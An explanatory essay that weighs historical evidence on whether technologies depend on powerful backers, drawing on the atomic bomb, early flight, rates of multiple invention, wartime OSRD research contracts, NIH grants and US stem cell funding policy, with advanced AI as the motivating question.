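# Do technologies depend on the support of powerful actors? The historical evidence and the case of advanced AI

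## What does it mean for a technology to depend on powerful actors?

Historians, economists and sociologists have long disagreed about what drives the development of technology. Some think inventions arrive roughly when the necessary knowledge and tools exist, regardless of who pays for them. Others think states, firms and other organised interests decide what engineers build and when. The disagreement matters whenever somebody proposes to hasten, slow or stop a technology. It has come up again over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which some people expect to arrive whatever its present funders decide. It is hard to judge whether they are right without first defining "depends on".

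A powerful actor is a state, a ruler, a large firm or a major funder whose money, law or force can change the course of a whole field. Backing is the money, equipment, legal permission or protection that such an actor gives to a technology. A war ministry that pays for experiments is a backer, but a bicycle shop that pays for its owners' experiments is not, because it isn't a powerful actor.

### Which stage, and which backer

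Support from powerful actors can matter at four stages: the discovery of a principle, the first working version, building at scale, and the spread to ordinary users. The economist Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, gives two examples of how far apart these stages can be. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but it remained an expensive toy for many centuries. Manufacture with interchangeable parts began in France and then, independently, in England, but it didn't take hold in either country, for lack of government interest or a market. Heilbroner credits its success in America mainly to government support, along with high wages and the absence of guilds. The industry therefore depended largely on the state, although the idea apparently did not.

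A technology can also need a backer without needing any particular one. If an army stops paying and a rival army or a company takes up the work within a few months, the first army was replaceable.

The word "regardless" is also ambiguous. People who say that a technology will come regardless may mean that it will come without help, or that it will come despite opposition. These are different claims, because a government may be able to enforce a ban on a technology cheap enough to need no help, while an expensive technology can fail without any opposition if nobody pays for it.

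A technology's dependence on its backing is how much later it would arrive without that backing, if it arrived at all. If the technology reaches a given stage at date T₁ with the backing and would have reached it at date T₀ without, its dependence is T₀ − T₁. A value of zero means that the backing made no difference to the date. In the extreme case, the technology would never have reached that stage without the backing, so T₀ does not exist. Dependence varies with the stage chosen and with which backers are assumed absent, since losing one backer will usually delay the technology less than losing all of them at once.

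Nobody can observe T₀, because history ran only once. Historians must rely on comparisons, such as other countries that attempted the same thing with less, or rivals who worked at the same time without a patron. The atomic bomb and the aeroplane offer good comparisons of both kinds, and they support opposite conclusions.

### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, lies towards the "never" end for anyone smaller than a great state. The discovery behind it was cheap. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in a Berlin laboratory in December 1938, and physicists in many countries soon understood the principle of a chain reaction. The expense came with the attempt to produce enough fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains such a reaction in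 a bomb. The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, gives the costs to the end of 1945:

| Site or purpose | Cost (1945 dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (uranium enrichment) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium production) | $390 million | 21% |
| Special materials, mostly uranium | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
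| Research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |
| Total | $1,890 million | |

Nearly three quarters of the total was spent on plant rather than running costs. Wellerstein argues that the bomb was more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Even a single bomb required the factories, so nobody could make a small, cheap one first and build the factories later. Two of the four stages, the first working version and building at scale, were therefore nearly the same step, and the backer had to pay for both before anyone knew that the weapon would work.

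The Manhattan Project's workforce grew from almost nothing to a peak of 125,310 in under two years. Workers kept leaving, so the total number who had worked on the bomb by August 1945 was much higher. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates it at about 485,000, or roughly one American in 250. Private industry supplied much of the skill. Contractors even built and managed the workers' towns, as the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* notes, and one of those towns, Oak Ridge, grew to about 75,000 people. But no company had its own reason to risk two billion dollars on a weapon that only a government would buy.

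The United States could afford the Manhattan Project, which took up a little under 1 percent of the country's spending on the war. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the project's cost through August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 prices, compared with $64 billion for tanks.

Britain saw the same opportunity earlier but could not build a bomb alone. In 1941 its MAUD Committee, a panel of scientists, judged a bomb "not just feasible, but inevitable", according to *Tube Alloys*, an encyclopedia article on the British project. The committee estimated that a plant for separating uranium would cost about £5 million, or some $20 million at the wartime exchange rate. K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant the Americans later built at Oak Ridge, cost $512 million. The American scientists who reviewed the British reports were less hopeful about the bomb's effectiveness, timing and cost,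 according to *The British Mission*. President Roosevelt ordered an all-out programme anyway, and Britain, despite its scientists' greater confidence, eventually merged its effort into his.

Germany started first, and the American standards agency NIST credits it with a two-year lead. Yet when Allied investigators reached the village of Haigerloch in April 1945, they found a reactor experiment of 664 uranium cubes that had not quite achieved a self-sustaining reaction. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago had achieved one in December 1942.

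An expert interviewed for DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?* attributes Germany's lag mainly to politics, saying that Hitler cut support in 1942. In Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, however, the physicist Werner Heisenberg recalls the spring of 1942 as the time when large funds first arrived. The two accounts may both be right, since a large sum for a laboratory can be far too little for a factory. Heisenberg added that he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 men. Max von Laue, another physicist, wrote to his son that Germany would never have granted resources on the Allied scale.

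Both men were prisoners in an English country house when they said this, and they had just learned of Hiroshima. Walker shows the group putting together a flattering legend in which they had never wanted to succeed. I would not trust them on their motives, but they are more believable on scale because the American accounts independently support them.

Walker argues that without the fear of a German bomb, there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945. He finds it equally hard to imagine the Soviet Union making a comparable effort without the American example. If he is right, the Soviet programme, which employed about 600,000 people by an estimate that Wellerstein repeats, was largely a response to the American one, and is weak evidence that another backer was ready to build the bomb first. Without the American project, there might have been no Soviet one for some time either.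 This is a historian's judgement about events that didn't happen, and it gives more support to the view that the bomb would have come years later without American backing than to the view that it would never have come.

### Powered flight

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had worked on aerodynamics for 17 years and had flown large unpiloted models, one of them for nearly 4,700 feet. In 1898 he secured $50,000 from the US War Department for a machine that would carry a pilot. Internal Smithsonian funds brought his spending to $73,000, according to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*. Linda Hall Library's *Langley's Aerodrome* describes the resulting craft, which was 52 feet long, had a 52-horsepower engine and was launched from a houseboat. The first launch failed in October 1903. On the second attempt, in December, the craft reared up almost vertically with its tail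 crushed and fell into the Potomac. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the pilot barely survived.

Nine days later Wilbur and Orville Wright flew at Kitty Hawk. Their whole development effort cost less than $1,000, which they paid from the profits of their bicycle business, according to the biographer David McCullough, cited in *Winning Without Subsidies* (Grinder and Cooper 2017). Langley had spent about seventy times as much.

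The timing makes this unusually clear evidence that the first working aeroplane did not depend on the War Department's support. The Wrights, whom the department had never paid, flew within two weeks of its project collapsing. The department's money was still of some use, since it helped Langley get an engine that was remarkably powerful for its day. The Wrights also drew on earlier work. In 1899 Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian for something to read, received a set of pamphlets and sent a dollar for Langley's own book. The $1,000 figure presumably also leaves out four years of the brothers' labour.

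Forty years later, the profits of a shop could not have paid for the most advanced work in aviation. Wellerstein roughly estimates that the 3,970 B-29s, the heavy bombers that carried the atomic bombs, cost $2.5 billion at about $640,000 each, excluding research and development. That is more than the Manhattan Project cost. A single B-29 cost over 600 times what the Wrights had spent on inventing the aeroplane, while prices in general had roughly doubled.

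Only states want bombers, so the B-29 doesn't show that passenger flight would have failed to grow on private money. But by the time of the B-29, only states could afford to build the most demanding aircraft in the thousands. Flight depended very little on powerful actors at first and came to depend on them heavily.

### Determinism, constructivism and momentum

Technological determinism is the family of views that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Heilbroner wrote a classic and fairly cautious statement of it. He held that the steam mill follows the hand mill, and nuclear power follows electricity, along a single path that industrialising societies must take in order. His evidence was that several people often make the same invention at about the same time, that technology makes few sudden leaps (nobody experimented with electricity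 in 1500), and that experts can predict broad capabilities decades ahead. He thought these patterns arose because a society cannot build what it does not understand or what its workshops cannot make. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for example, struggled to fit a piston to a cylinder long after people knew that steam could move things. Heilbroner admitted that his case fell short of proof. He limited the claim to societies that want to develop such technology, and he allowed that rewards and public policy steer where it advances. Even on his view, backers can affect when technologies arrive and how they are used, but not their order. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has since based a version of determinism on economic and military competition.

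Social constructivism holds instead that social groups and their interests decide which technologies engineers build and in what form. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, retells the best-known example, from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. In the late nineteenth century, sports cyclists, touring cyclists, elderly men and women riders posed different problems, makers designed different bicycles to solve them, and the relative power of these groups determined which design survived. Hughes, a historian of electric power, also compares Chicago, which had one consolidated electricity supply early in the twentieth century, with greater London, which had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies. London's supply was fragmented because Parliament had passed a series of laws from 1882 that kept it within old local boundaries,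 not because British engineers were behind their rivals. As a result, Londoners paid more for electricity and used less of it. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, reports that historians who look closely at the origins of technologies generally see them as social products. That may well be right, but examples like these mostly concern the form, price and reach of technologies that were adopted anyway, as electricity was in London.

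With his idea of momentum, Hughes tried to accommodate both views. He studied whole systems, which for electric power included utilities, banks, engineering schools and regulators as well as dynamos and grids. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that he attributed the course of these systems to both social pressures and technical possibilities. The balance between the two shifts as a system ages. While it is young, a legislature or an investor can still redirect it or cut off its funding. Once it is large, so much capital has been sunk into it, and so many people and organisations have a stake in it, that outsiders find it hard to change, and it begins to look as though it runs by its own logic.

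The essay *Momentum* describes part of the mechanism. Large companies buy up their smaller suppliers and try to control the unions that represent their workers. Electricity companies extend their grids because efficiency depends on serving a wide area, where demand varies through the day. Each such step brings into the system something that could have constrained it. Mature systems can also decline, and *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, extends Hughes's sequence of phases to cover this.

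As a technology gains momentum and grows, it costs more, so it needs rich backers more than it did before. But the number of backers with a reason to continue usually grows too, which makes each of them easier to replace. Aviation fit this description in 1945, when several governments and many firms were committed to it.

The Manhattan Project's enormous size did little to protect it while its only customer, the US government, decided its future. Its workforce fell from September 1945 until late 1946. Part of the decline was to be expected once the job was done, but Wellerstein links it to post-war uncertainty and dithering in Congress.

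## If one inventor had failed, would another have succeeded?

Langley's failure did not delay powered flight, because the Wrights succeeded. It is less clear whether someone else would have succeeded if the Wrights had failed too. One way to judge is by how many other people were close to the same invention. The most general evidence on whether inventors can be replaced is multiple invention, in which people working independently make the same thing or nearly the same thing.

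### From lists to rates

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They compiled it from histories of science, and most entries are scientific findings rather than machines. The list includes the calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray). By 1961 another sociologist, Robert Merton, had found 261 cases, according to Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Construction Physics, 2025). The idea of multiple discovery had itself been rediscovered repeatedly. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton names Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among those who had remarked on it, and complains that nobody had taken it further.

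The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists prove only that multiple discovery is possible. To know how common it is, one would also have to count discoveries made by only one person. Even that count would be hard to interpret because, as Ogburn himself noted, nobody has a reason to reinvent something that is already widely known.

The lists also depend on what their compilers count as the same invention. For the incandescent lamp, Ogburn and Thomas name claimants from 1838 and 1846, while Potter names Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, who patented their lamps in 1880. Ogburn and Thomas list Langley with the Wrights under "flying machine", although his piloted craft never flew.

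Merton drew a much bolder conclusion from his cases. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, when only one person made a discovery, others would usually have made it too if they had not heard the news first. The historian John Hedley Brooke thinks scientists' worry about being first is one of the more plausible arguments for this. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber found more than 150 occasions on which Sigmund Freud showed an interest in questions of priority, though his biographer said they bored him. Such behaviour suggests that scientists expect rivals, but it doesn't show how often they are right. Merton's claim is also very hard to refute, since he can describe any unique discovery as a multiple that never had the chance to happen.

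### Potter's count of 190 inventions

Potter tried to measure a rate. He took the roughly 190 inventions dated 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, choosing that period partly because he expected it to be well documented. For each invention, he looked for other people who had worked on the same thing and sorted what he found into three categories.

The loosest category covers descriptions of an invention, which Potter counts only if they include a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. In 1926 the physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a device similar to the transistor, which came to light when Bell Labs sought to patent its own in 1948. Lilienfeld probably never built one, and he almost certainly couldn't have made it work with the materials of his day. A stricter category covers serious attempts to build the invention, including failures, if the approach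 was sound. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia using high pressure and a metal catalyst and failed, but Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded with the same approach, so Potter counts Ostwald's work as a multiple effort. The strictest category covers multiple successes or near-successes, such as Edison's and Swan's lamps, the jet engines of Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain, and the integrated circuits that Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce patented in 1959.

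Potter also had to decide whether the efforts were independent. A rival who merely copied the first inventor might have done nothing without him. Thomas Hancock apparently began work on vulcanising rubber only after he had obtained a sample of Charles Goodyear's, and Peter Durand seems to have patented in England a method of preserving food that Nicolas Appert had developed. Potter tried to leave out such derivative work. He did not exclude people merely because they might have known of other efforts, and he generally believed historians who said that two efforts were independent. Some cases remained doubtful. Werner von Siemens had access to a publication about Fyodor Pirotsky's electric tram, for example, but nobody knows whether he took the idea from it.

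More than one inventor worked on 105 of the 190 inventions (55 percent), and more than one succeeded or nearly succeeded with 72 (38 percent). Seven men in four countries, unknown to one another, discovered stainless steel. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, when the American Cyrus McCormick first operated his. The share of inventions that more than one inventor worked on changed little between 1800 and 1970, although multiple successes and near-successes may have become rarer in the twentieth century. The share also varied little between electrical, chemical, mechanical, electronic and medical inventions.

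The 38 percent figure is the better guide to whether somebody else would have succeeded. Lilienfeld's patent shows that the idea of a transistor did not depend on Bell Labs, but he could not have built a working one in 1926. Similarly, Ostwald tried and failed to synthesize ammonia, so it is unclear how long the world would have waited for it without Haber and Bosch.

### Much lower rates in science and patents

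Clancy collects studies that start from whole populations of papers or patents rather than from famous examples. The best may be Hill and Stein (2020) on structural biology, where researchers determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Almost everyone in the field deposits a finished model in a shared database, usually in confidence, before publishing it. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had worked on closely related proteins without knowing it, even when one team published first. They found multiple discovery for 2.9 percent of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

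An older survey had a similar result. In 1966 the sociologist Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics whether anyone had anticipated their work. About 63 percent said this had happened at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 percent said it had already happened on their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 percent.

Patents give two very different figures. Until 2013 American law awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply, so the patent office held formal proceedings when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 of these disputes between 1998 and 2014. Clancy compares them with the 6.3 million successful applications from which they probably came, which gives a rate of 0.02 percent. (Potter quotes this as a yearly rate, but it is a share of applications.)

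The other figure concerns later reinvention. Over roughly ten years, examiners cited about 14 percent of a large set of patents when rejecting someone else's application as not new. Many of those applicants could narrow their claims and try again. Clancy estimates that at most 57 percent of such rejections ended the application, so at most about 8 percent of the patents were truly reinvented. This figure may include people who copied an invention and tried to disguise it, but it misses everyone who searched the records, found that the idea was taken and gave up. Clancy puts little weight on the number.

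| Sample | What counts as a multiple | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 190 major inventions, 1800–1970 (Potter) | A plausible description, attempt or success by someone else | 55% |
| The same 190 inventions | A success or near-success by someone else | 38% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 (Hill and Stein) | Two teams working at once on closely related proteins | 2.9% |
| Scientists' projects, 1966 (Hagstrom) | Someone else gets there first during the project | About 2.5% |
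| US patents issued 1999–2007 | A later application that fails because the invention is not new | At most about 8% in a decade |
| Successful US patent applications, about 1996–2012 | A formal dispute over who invented first | 0.02% |

### Why the figures differ so much

Much of the difference comes from the choice of sample. Potter took only inventions from a list of the most historic ones, and he suspects that important problems attract more people. The protein data support this suspicion. According to Clancy, the most popular cluster of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. Papers on proteins that more than one team had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

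Fame may exaggerate the effect, though. Historians have searched hard for the forgotten rivals of Bell and Edison, but hardly anyone writes the history of a minor improvement to a valve, so some minor inventors may have had rivals we don't know about.

Clancy also thinks this redundancy fails for ideas whose importance becomes clear only later, because few people work on them at the time. Potter's list includes both inventions of this kind, such as electrical induction, and inventions whose value was obvious from the start, such as the miners' safety lamp. He takes the high overall rate as a sign that the danger is small, but admits this is weak evidence because he did not calculate separate rates for the two kinds.

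The rate of 0.02 percent counts only rivals who both applied for patents and then went through a formal dispute to a decision, so it would not include a failed attempt like Ostwald's. INSEAD Knowledge adds that several teams can share the credit for a scientific discovery, but not for a technological invention. Duplicated work is easier to trace in science, where whoever comes second can often still publish, than in engineering, where they may have nothing to file.

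Finally, the figures cover different lengths of time. Clancy shows why this matters by imagining that a researcher drops an idea. If there is a constant probability p each year that someone else completes it, the chance that nobody has done so after t years is (1 − p)ᵗ. If p is 2 to 3 percent, the chance that the idea is still missing after twenty years is between 54 and 67 percent. If the 2 to 3 percent applies to a two-year project rather than a single year, that chance rises to between 74 and 82 percent.

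The same arithmetic removes much of the apparent conflict with Potter. At 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that at least one other person succeeds within twenty years is 33 to 46 percent, and Potter's figure for successes and near-successes is 38 percent. The match may be a coincidence, since he used no twenty-year limit and the inventions he studied are far from typical. But his rate would look high beside one for a single project because it accumulates over decades. He counted work from well before the famous version of an invention, such as the electric telegraphs that other people proposed or built between 1804 and 1816, before Samuel Morse began in 1832.

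The calculation also gives a rough estimate of how much an invention depends on a single inventor. If the yearly probability p is constant, the average wait for the next inventor is 1/p years, or 33 to 50 years for an ordinary idea at Clancy's rates. For important ideas, he tries a rate of 10 percent a year, which would cut the average wait to 10 years and leave only a 12 percent chance that the idea was still missing after 20. The 10 percent rate is illustrative, and the yearly probability may well change as knowledge grows. Still, the evidence on important problems makes it likely that losing one inventor usually delays a major invention much less than a minor one.

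### Replaceable inventors, shared backers

Potter treats a high rate of multiple invention as evidence that broad historical forces drive technical progress more than a few geniuses do. That seems right, but those forces can include governments and large firms. Gray's telephone shows that the world did not need Bell, but not that it could have had a telephone network without a rich company. Western Union, the telegraph firm, owned the rights to Gray's invention and fought Bell's company for them until 1879. Bell and Gray also shared one backer, the government, since both went to its patent office for legal protection within a few hours of each other.

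The other pairs also had much in common. Kilby and Noyce both worked for American semiconductor companies. Whittle was an officer in the Royal Air Force, and von Ohain developed his engine at the German aircraft maker Heinkel. The jet engine is better evidence than the telephone that one particular backer was replaceable, since Britain and Germany were rivals. But it is not evidence that jet engines would have come as soon if no air force or aircraft maker had wanted one. To show that, a historian would need a rival who succeeded without comparable help, as the Wrights did.

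Merton thought discoveries became nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools had accumulated and enough investigators were working on the problem. A patron can do little to speed up the general growth of knowledge, but can easily change how many people work on a problem. Merton noted that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed, so they cannot say how many attempts it takes to make success likely. He warned that if funders give a single grant to avoid duplication, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time.

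Merton's view of genius leads to the same difficulty. He thought that other people would eventually repeat a great scientist's work, but that it would take a considerable number of them, each making some of the discoveries. Replacing one exceptional person may therefore require funding a whole field of ordinary researchers.

A better test of institutions would compare communities that could not easily learn from each other. Clancy describes two partial cases. During the First World War, scientists on each side received the other side's journals more than a year late, and the share of their citations going to enemy work fell by 85 percent. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) compared the titles of scientific papers and found that the two sides' topics moved further apart each year. Some of this divergence remained after the journals circulated again.

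The Cold War lasted much longer. In Moscow, Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of mathematicians over four decades, and one of its members, Vladimir Arnold, founded a new field of geometry. Americans did much less in these subjects than the size of their profession would suggest. When contact resumed around 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague and found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Institutions apparently did affect what mathematicians discovered, and for decades at a time.

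Neither separation was complete, and both cases concern science more than technology. It is unclear how much the differences mattered. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the total output of American mathematics and the citations to it changed little. The most important ideas may have crossed the border anyway, or both sides may have found them independently. Historians can also compare whole societies over much longer periods, though they disagree about which societies count as separate evidence.

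### How much would change if history ran again?

Path dependence is the degree to which early choices or accidents determine where a technology ends up. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy borrows a thought experiment from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. Gould expected a radically different result. Clancy asks whether a second run of human history would still produce steam engines, railways and computers.

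Much of Clancy's case for strong path dependence rests on the number of possible technologies. Inventors often combine old things to make new ones, and the number of combinations grows extremely fast. A hundred components have 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, or about 10³⁰. Nobody could try more than a tiny fraction of them, and he thinks inventors and scientists explore the possibilities rather haphazardly. A few of the options they find get an early lead, often by accident, and keep it because success attracts further success.

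Yet most of those combinations would be useless. If few are useful, people starting from different places may keep arriving at the same ones, as unrelated species sometimes evolve similar bodies. The regularities of nature are the same for everyone, and there are probably many ways to discover them. Human inventors, unlike evolution, can also look ahead. Clancy therefore doubts that a second run of history would produce technologies based on entirely different principles. He expects path dependence to be strong for timing, order and detail, but weaker for the major paradigms, which he suspects would tend to appear eventually in some form.

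This agrees fairly well with the counts, since major inventions have many near-inventors and ordinary ones have few. But a major technology that is inevitable in Clancy's sense could still arrive decades later without its backers, and he believes that policies to steer technology can have a large effect.

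## What changes when powerful funders pay for research or withdraw?

Rival inventors often share a backer, so counts of multiple invention cannot show how much the backer's money mattered. An alternative is to look at what happened after a government or a large firm paid for a field, but the results are hard to interpret because funders do not choose fields at random.

### Why a funded success proves little

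If a ministry pays for battery research and better batteries appear ten years later, they might have appeared without the funding. The ministry may have picked batteries because engineers already expected progress there. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Gleevec, a leukaemia drug that grew out of research on how cells signal to each other. Its success gave both the government and drug companies a reason to spend more on cell signalling. Public funding and company patents could therefore have risen together even if the funding achieved nothing.

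Public money can also crowd out private money. If a company would have paid for a project but lets the government pay instead, the government can point to a success it did not cause.

A natural experiment gets round the problem of selection by using a change in funding that had little to do with the field's prospects, such as one caused by a war, an election or a quirk in the rules. It also needs a comparison group that the change did not affect. The simplest calculation is called difference in differences:

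effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

Here A is the output of the affected field, B is the output of the comparison group, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the change. If the affected field grows from 100 patents a year to 150 while the comparison group grows from 100 to 130, the estimated effect is 20 patents, not 50. This assumes that both would have grown equally without the change. Nobody can observe whether this is true, but economists can at least check whether the two groups' output moved in parallel beforehand.

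### American research contracts in the Second World War

Before 1940 the US government paid for very little research outside agriculture, and many academics preferred this. During the war the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), headed by the engineer Vannevar Bush, signed more than 2,200 contracts with firms and universities, worth over $9 billion in recent prices. The contracts covered radar, sonar, rockets, penicillin, early computing and the first work on fission, which the Manhattan Project later took over. At the peak, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the pre-war share.

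Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-Started*, matched the OSRD's records to American patents. They grouped these patents into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county. They measured each cluster's exposure by the share of its patents from 1941 to 1948 that came from OSRD-funded work, and followed its patenting from 1930 to 1970.

The OSRD wanted results fast and gave contracts to whoever seemed able to deliver them. Nearly half its funding went to MIT, Harvard and Caltech, which all had people among the OSRD's leaders. Gross and Sampat argue that this selection matters less than it might seem, because the OSRD chose projects to win the war rather than for their commercial future. For example, it put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because it expected rockets to matter only in later wars. It put the main radar laboratory at MIT, although Boston was not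 a centre of electronics, because MIT had a few scientists who knew about microwaves and was near an airport and the ocean, which were useful for tests. Better evidence is that, before the war, patenting had grown at about the same pace in the clusters that would later get a lot of OSRD money as in those that would get little.

After the war the two groups diverged. Clusters where the OSRD's share of patents was twice as high were patenting 20 percent more by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. By 1970, the clusters with the highest OSRD shares were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents. The most dramatic case was Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, where communications patents rose nearly 30-fold during the war, fell back to the pre-war level, and by 1965 had climbed to more than ten times that level.

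The OSRD closed after the war, yet its effects kept growing for 25 years. Gross and Sampat tested several explanations. Most of the extra patents did not cite OSRD patents, and most did not come from firms that had worked for the OSRD. The growth did not depend on later government money either, since it was about as strong in clusters where the government funded little post-war research as in those where it funded a lot. The most likely explanation is that the wartime work gathered enough skilled people and firms in one place to attract others. Existing firms moved in, new ones started, and patenting spread from one dominant firm to many. This looks like the momentum Hughes described in electric power, and it means a field can need a powerful backer to take off without needing one to keep going.

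However, almost the whole effect came from the 5 percent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s. Clusters with only a little OSRD work declined after the war, perhaps because inventive work moved to places with more of it. The gap of 40 to 50 percent may therefore include some relocation, so it does not measure the gain for the whole country.

Gross and Sampat compared American patents with British and French ones across 131 classes of technology to see whether the overall direction of American invention had changed. In the quarter of classes with the most OSRD involvement, American patenting was over 40 percent higher after the war than British and French patenting would predict. Electronics and communications gained the most. War damage in Europe cannot easily explain this, because it would have had to hurt electronics more than other fields. But Britain also paid for war research,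 including work on radar, so the comparison is only between more and less state backing.

### Medical grants near the cut-off

The OSRD was an exceptional programme, so we may not learn much from it about ordinary research budgets. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, funded 28 percent of the country's medical research in 2008. Azoulay and his co-authors used the way the NIH awards grants to find nearly random changes in funding.

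At the NIH, committees of scientists each rank the applications on one scientific topic, such as cell signalling. The NIH's institutes, most of which cover a disease or a part of the body, then fund applications from all the committees in order of rank until the money runs out. An application near the cut-off may succeed or fail depending on how applications to committees on other topics happened to rank.

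Azoulay and his co-authors illustrate this with the ten cancer applications closest to the cut-off, five just above it and five just below, each for $2 million. Five of the ten are on cell signalling, so if luck alone decided, its expected share would be 2.5 grants, or $5 million. It gets two grants, or $4 million, a "windfall" of minus $1 million. Tumour physiology, the topic of the other five, gets three grants and a windfall of plus $1 million. In the real data, they compared actual with expected funding among applications within 25 places of the cut-off, and asked whether research areas with larger windfalls later produced more company patents. An area's windfall in one year did not predict its total funding in the year before or after. It probably would have if windfalls reflected enthusiasm for a rising field.

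An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to an estimated 2.7 more patents by private companies. The estimate includes every company patent that drew on research similar to what the NIH had funded, even if the patent had no direct link to a grant. If public money had merely replaced company money, this total would not have risen, so the result is evidence against complete crowding out.

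The estimate is imprecise, though, with a standard error of about 1.4 and a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly zero to 5.3. It has also changed between versions of the paper. NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015) gave 3.1, while the abstract of the 2015 working paper gives 2.3. A simpler method, which compares research areas over time without using windfalls, gives a much more precise 3.2 but protects less against selection. It seems safe to say that the grants increased private invention, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

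More of the extra patents were for other diseases than for the one the money was meant for. This helps explain why companies might not replace NIH funding if the NIH withdrew, since they could not know in advance where the results would be useful or whether they would own them. Similarly, *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs* reports that very little of the NIH funding behind new drugs leads to the patents that keep competitors out.

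The same $10 million produced only about 0.08 patents on drugs that had reached clinical trials or the market, or about one for every $125 million. *The Relative Contributions of NIH and Private Sector Funding* (Schulthess, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) followed 23,230 grants from 2000 and identified 41 therapies that reached clinical trials, of which 18 won approval. (The lead author works for a consultancy.) An earlier study, cited by Azoulay and his co-authors, started instead from the drugs approved between 1988 and 2005 and found that over 40 percent cited an NIH-funded publication. The two findings are compatible because many drugs draw on NIH-funded research even though few grants lead to a drug. Neither study shows how many of the drugs would not have been developed without the NIH.

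### When Washington limited money for stem cells

In 1998 James Thomson and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Congress had barred federal money for research that created or destroyed human embryos, so Thomson used money from Geron, a biotechnology company. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing lines of these cells, but not for creating or studying new ones. He did not restrict private or state funding.

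Bush's policy on embryonic stem cell research limited federal funding rather than withdrawing it. The Clinton administration had invited grant proposals but never paid out any money, so Bush's policy opened the first clear route to federal funds. But scientists had expected more, and mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved cell lines, which made them less useful for treating patients.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, identified 16 important articles on these cells from before the policy and counted the later papers that cited them, separating those by American authors from the rest. They did the same with articles on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes, to allow for the possibility that American science was losing ground to other countries anyway. RNA interference was also an American breakthrough of 1998 and caused similar excitement, but the policy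 did not affect it, and researchers could not easily switch between the two fields.

American output fell 51 percent below the expected level in 2001 and 59 percent below it in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall averaged 29 percent from 2004 to 2007 and was no longer statistically significant by 2007. Furman and colleagues estimate that the shortfall over the whole period was 35 to 40 percent.

The drop in 2001 came too early for a policy announced that August to explain much of it, since a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and his co-authors attribute it to uncertainty around the 2000 election and the new administration's decision to put stem cell proposals on hold. They concede that uncertainty, rather than the policy itself, may also have discouraged later work. Either way, the federal government's choices seem to have slowed the field for several years. The later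 return to a normal number of papers each year did not replace those missing from earlier years.

The recovery came mainly from researchers with other sources of support. Output was about 33 percent below the expected level on average at 25 leading American universities and 46 percent below it at other American institutions. The leading universities had nearly recovered soon after 2003. Harvard's stem cell institute, founded in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, but it had to keep its work on unapproved cells physically separate from federally funded laboratories. The number of American papers with foreign co-authors fell significantly only in 2001. State governments helped later. New Jersey was the first to pay for research projects, in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

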